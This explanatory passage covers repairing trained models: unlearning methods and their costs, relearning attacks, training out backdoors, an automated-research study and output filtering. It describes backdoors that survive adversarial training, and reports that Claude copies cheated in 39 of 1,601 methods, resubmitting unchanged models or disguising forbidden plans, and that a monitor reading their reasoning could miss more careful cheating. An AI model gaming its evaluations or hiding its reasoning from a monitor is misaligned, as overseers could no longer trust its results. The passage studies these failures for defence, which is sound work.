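Machine unlearning would spare what the model learned from other data. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, define success by comparison with a model that never trained on the data. Let *D* be the full dataset, *D*′ the dataset without the record in question, *A* the training procedure and *U* the unlearning procedure. Unlearning succeeds if, for every set *S* of possible models,

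P[*U*(*A*(*D*)) ∈ *S*] = P[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

This resembles differential privacy with ε and δ both set to zero, but it covers only the records someone has asked to delete, so the model can still learn from the rest.

Nobody can confirm from a model's weights alone that it meets this definition, because training runs on the same data can produce different weights, and runs on different data could in principle produce the same ones. Any proof must therefore be based on the procedure that produced the weights. Without such a proof, researchers train a second model without the data and compare the two models' behavior, which is practical only for small models or small amounts of fine-tuning data.

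### Retraining all or part of the model

Retraining from scratch without the data satisfies the definition automatically, but it is very expensive. The larger Olmo 3 Think model took about 56 days to train, and a developer might receive thousands of deletion requests a year. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that a developer could collect requests and retrain periodically, but privacy laws often set deadlines for deletion.

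A developer who has saved earlier versions of the model can retrain from the last one saved before the data was used. If the bicycle mechanic's page was used once, at a random point in training, this avoids on average half the work of retraining from scratch. After a poisoning attack, it avoids almost none. With 250 poisoned documents at random positions, the first appears on average 0.4% (1/251) of the way through the run.

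Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the cost by planning for deletion in advance. Their method, SISA, trains one model on each of *S* separate parts of the data and has the models vote, like the voting defence against poisoning. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model that used it. If *K* requests arrive together and fall into parts at random, the expected share of training to repeat is about

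1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*

| Records to delete | Share of training to repeat, with 20 parts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 250 | Practically 100% |

The last row covers the poisoning attack discussed earlier. Sharding doesn't reduce retraining if the poisoned documents are scattered over all 20 parts, but if the developer has kept each web domain within one part and the attacker used only one domain, only one model needs retraining.

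SISA also divides each part into *R* slices. The program trains on the first slice, saves the weights, adds the second slice, and so on. To delete a record, it returns to the version saved just before that record's slice. On average, it then has to repeat

2/3 + 1/(3*R*)

of that model's training, so slicing saves at most a third. With 20 parts and 50 slices, deleting one record should take about 3.4% of the original training.

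In experiments with those settings, SISA handled eight requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 requests on a set of photographed house numbers 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of images with 1,000 categories, SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests. Accuracy there (counting an answer as right if it was among the model's top five guesses) fell by 19.45 points because each model had too few examples of each category.

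Starting from a pretrained model reduced this kind of loss to under one point on another image set. But the guarantee then covers only the later training. To remove someone's data from the pretrained model, the developer has to retrain that model too.

Voting has the same drawbacks for a large language model here as when it is used to defend against poisoning. Using fewer parts reduces these drawbacks but makes each deletion require more computation. *SoK* (2026) says this trade-off limits the approach as models grow. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) adds that a developer can't apply sharding to a model that has already finished training. SISA is more practical for a small classifier, such as one that a hospital trains on patients' records, expecting deletion requests.

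### Approximate unlearning and relearning

Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights instead of training new ones. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), most methods for language models fine-tune the model on the data that it should forget, called the forget set. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards, so that the model gives this text a lower probability. To protect its other abilities, the developer also trains it on a retain set of data to keep. If *L*_F and *L*_R are the model's losses on the two sets, the program tries to minimise

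*L*_R − λ*L*_F

where λ controls how strongly the model has to forget. There is no limit to how large *L*_F can become, so the program can keep lowering the total by making the model worse and worse on the forget set, and may damage related knowledge along the way. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) reduces this problem by pushing less hard once the text has become unlikely. A third method, RMU, changes the activations in one layer when the model processes the forget set.

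These methods take far less compute than retraining, but without proof that the result resembles a retrained model. Like refusals, they may hide knowledge without deleting it. Researchers test for this with a relearning attack, in which they fine-tune the model briefly on some of the forgotten material and see how quickly the rest returns. They need to compare the result with that of a model that never trained on the material, because any model will learn something from the fine-tuning.

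*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) ran such an attack on Llama 2 models that had unlearned part of TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. Models treated with gradient ascent or NPO recovered the answers quickly, as did models trained to reply that they didn't know. The paper's own method, DareU, slowed the recovery but did not match retraining.

Scores before an attack are a poor guide to scores afterwards. *BLADE* (2026) reports a TOFU test of eight methods in which an AI judge gave the BLADE method the highest combined score, 0.970 out of 1, followed by PDU at 0.828. Both scores fell after a single pass of fine-tuning on the forget set. Because that attack used the whole forget set, some of the apparent recovery may have been new learning.

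The attack in *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) used less of the material. After each model had unlearned 10% of its dataset, the attacker fine-tuned it on a random tenth of that data. *Spectral Unlearning* then measured the shortest prompt that made the model regenerate the rest of an answer. It compared two ways of applying several unlearning methods, adjusting each weight separately or adjusting each block of weights as a matrix. The matrix version resisted the attack better with every method. Combined with NPO, it stayed close to a model that had never trained on the unlearned data.

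*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that unlearned knowledge returns so easily because existing methods mostly alter the directions in which activations vary most, which relearning readily restores. The paper proposes altering directions with less variation instead, and reports much less recovery on tests of hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

These results are encouraging, but an attacker can train for longer than the researchers did, and a developer who releases the weights should assume that somebody will. That developer should prefer to filter dangerous knowledge out of the data before pretraining. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, this filtering resisted fine-tuning much better than the later safeguards they tried.

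### Training a backdoor out

Further fine-tuning replaces a behaviour without trying to remove the data that taught it, which can be enough for a backdoor. Bourtoule and colleagues leave poisoning out of their study because their definition of unlearning is stricter than a poisoned model needs. The victim of a poisoning attack mainly wants the attack to stop working, while the mechanic may want her page to have no influence at all.

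If the developer knows the trigger, the obvious repair is to add it to many ordinary prompts and train the model to answer them normally. The training should also include variants of the trigger, since an approximate version often works. If the developer doesn't know the trigger, they can only train on clean data and hope that the backdoor fades. The strongest backdoor that Hu and colleagues tested hardly faded. Adversarial training may only make the backdoor harder to find, as it did with some of the *Sleeper Agents* models.

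The developer can also suppress the internal features that a backdoor uses, but in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments the effect varied widely with how the attacker had planted the backdoor. Whichever repair the developer chooses, a colleague should withhold some variants of the trigger from training and test the repaired model on them. The colleague should also fine-tune a copy of the repaired model on a few poisoned examples and compare it with a clean model fine-tuned on the same examples, to see whether the backdoor returns unusually fast.

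### Automated correction of harmful tendencies

Fine-tuning is also the usual repair for a harmful tendency, and finding the right training data normally takes researchers a lot of trial and error. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether an AI system could do this work. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to correct in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery, reward hacking and leaking private information.

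Five copies of Claude worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each copy repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and received the model's scores on three to five tests. It knew which tests were used but could not see the questions. The rules barred the copies from training the model on their own answers or those of a stronger model, so most methods used selected answers from the model under repair.

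For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score of 1 the method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They combined the tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third would score 43%, compared with 63% under an ordinary average. They also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

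Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the original model on a test that Claude had not known about. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in longer conversations designed to provoke the fault, the repaired models did better in almost every comparison. When Claude optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so the variety of tests seems to matter a good deal.

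Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, giving them up to eight hours each. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The researchers could not try out their ideas and improve them, while Claude's score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well partly by luck.

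A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, Claude had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by luck. In others, Claude had imitated the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan. No cheating method became the reported result for any fault, but the monitor relied partly on Claude's written reasoning, where a model that cheated more carefully might leave no sign of it.

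In a further experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap with around 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released model. This is weaker evidence than the hidden tests for the small models, because Sonnet had been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the 65%.

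The study is good evidence that an AI system can find repairs for faults that people already know how to measure. It doesn't help with faults that nobody has a test for. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which matters because even harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training. The paper's title refers to "well-characterized" failures, so it fits these results better than the title of the version on Anthropic's research blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

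### Blocking the output

The least thorough repair leaves the model unchanged and checks its answers. A filter compares each answer with a list of forbidden text, or a classifier predicts whether the answer is harmful, and the service withholds any answer that fails either check. A developer can add a filter within hours, so it is a useful first response while a slower repair is under way.

Filters work only when people use the model through the service, since anyone with the weights can run it without them. Filters also miss variations, so one for the mechanic's phone number would have to recognise it with spaces, in words and in other languages. Bogen and colleagues observe that the developer may have to keep the information it is trying to suppress. Storing a hash of the phone number instead would do little to keep it secret, since a computer can quickly try every possible number.

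### The argument against relying on unlearning

Bogen and colleagues argue that "unlearning" has come to mean both removing the influence of certain data from the weights and stopping a model from producing certain outputs. Most methods for language models attempt only the second. These methods can't satisfy a law that requires the first, because the data may still be affecting the model.

Even perfect removal of data doesn't guarantee that a model's outputs will change. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, yet it can draw Mickey Mouse because people had shared their own photographs of him. Removing a patient's records doesn't stop a model from inferring the patient's illness. People can also use harmless outputs for harmful purposes, which changing the model's weights can't control.

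Deciding what to remove is also difficult. If somebody asks a company to delete their photographs, it is unclear whether this should include family pictures or crowd scenes with them in the background. The company has to remove enough to fix the problem without damaging knowledge that nobody objected to.

A defender of unlearning can accept most of this and still find the methods useful. A company that keeps its weights private may only need to stop dangerous answers, and an outsider who can't fine-tune the model can't run a relearning attack on it. Suppression also has some legal precedent. In 2019, the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain search results about people who asked, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues themselves expect unlearning to have limited benefits and want policymakers to judge it by a standard of reasonable effort.

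The newer methods weaken one part of the argument, because *Spectral Unlearning* came close to matching a retrained model under a relearning attack. But that test measured outputs, so it does not prove that the data no longer influences the model. The reply about private weights works for dangerous knowledge, but much less well for the mechanic if her complaint is that the company used her page at all. To address that complaint, the company would need to retrain the model without her page, or at least commit to leaving it out of the next one.

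### Choosing a repair

A developer should normally block the harmful output first, because that is quickest, and then repair the data before the model, because retraining on uncorrected data would bring the fault back. Where the law allows, the developer should also keep a copy of the faulty model under restricted access, because without it nobody can show that the repair made a difference.

| Problem | Repair to the data | Evidence that it worked | Repair to the model | Evidence that it worked |
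|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned source | Delete everything from the source and any copies elsewhere | Searches for the planted text find nothing, and hashes match the cleaned files | Retrain from a version saved before the first poisoned document, or train against the trigger if that costs too much | Unseen variants of the trigger fail, and the backdoor returns no faster than a clean model would learn it |
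| Deletion request | Delete the person's records and keep them out of later collections | Searches for names, numbers and reworded copies find nothing | Block the information now and retrain without the records at the next scheduled run | Training logs show that the run used the cleaned corpus, and repeated extraction attempts do no better than on a model that never had the records |
| Dangerous knowledge | Filter the subject out before the next pretraining run | A small model trained on the filtered data scores near chance on the subject | Retrain on the filtered data if the weights will be public; otherwise use unlearning, refusals and output filters | The model relearns the subject no faster than one that never trained on it, and safeguards hold when the prompt supplies the facts |
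| Harmful tendency | Correct the examples, ratings or rewards that taught it, and remove text that the faulty model wrote | A new model trained on the corrected data does not develop the tendency | Fine-tune on varied examples of good conduct | The tendency stays rare in hidden tests and long tasks, including after further training, with no serious loss of ability |
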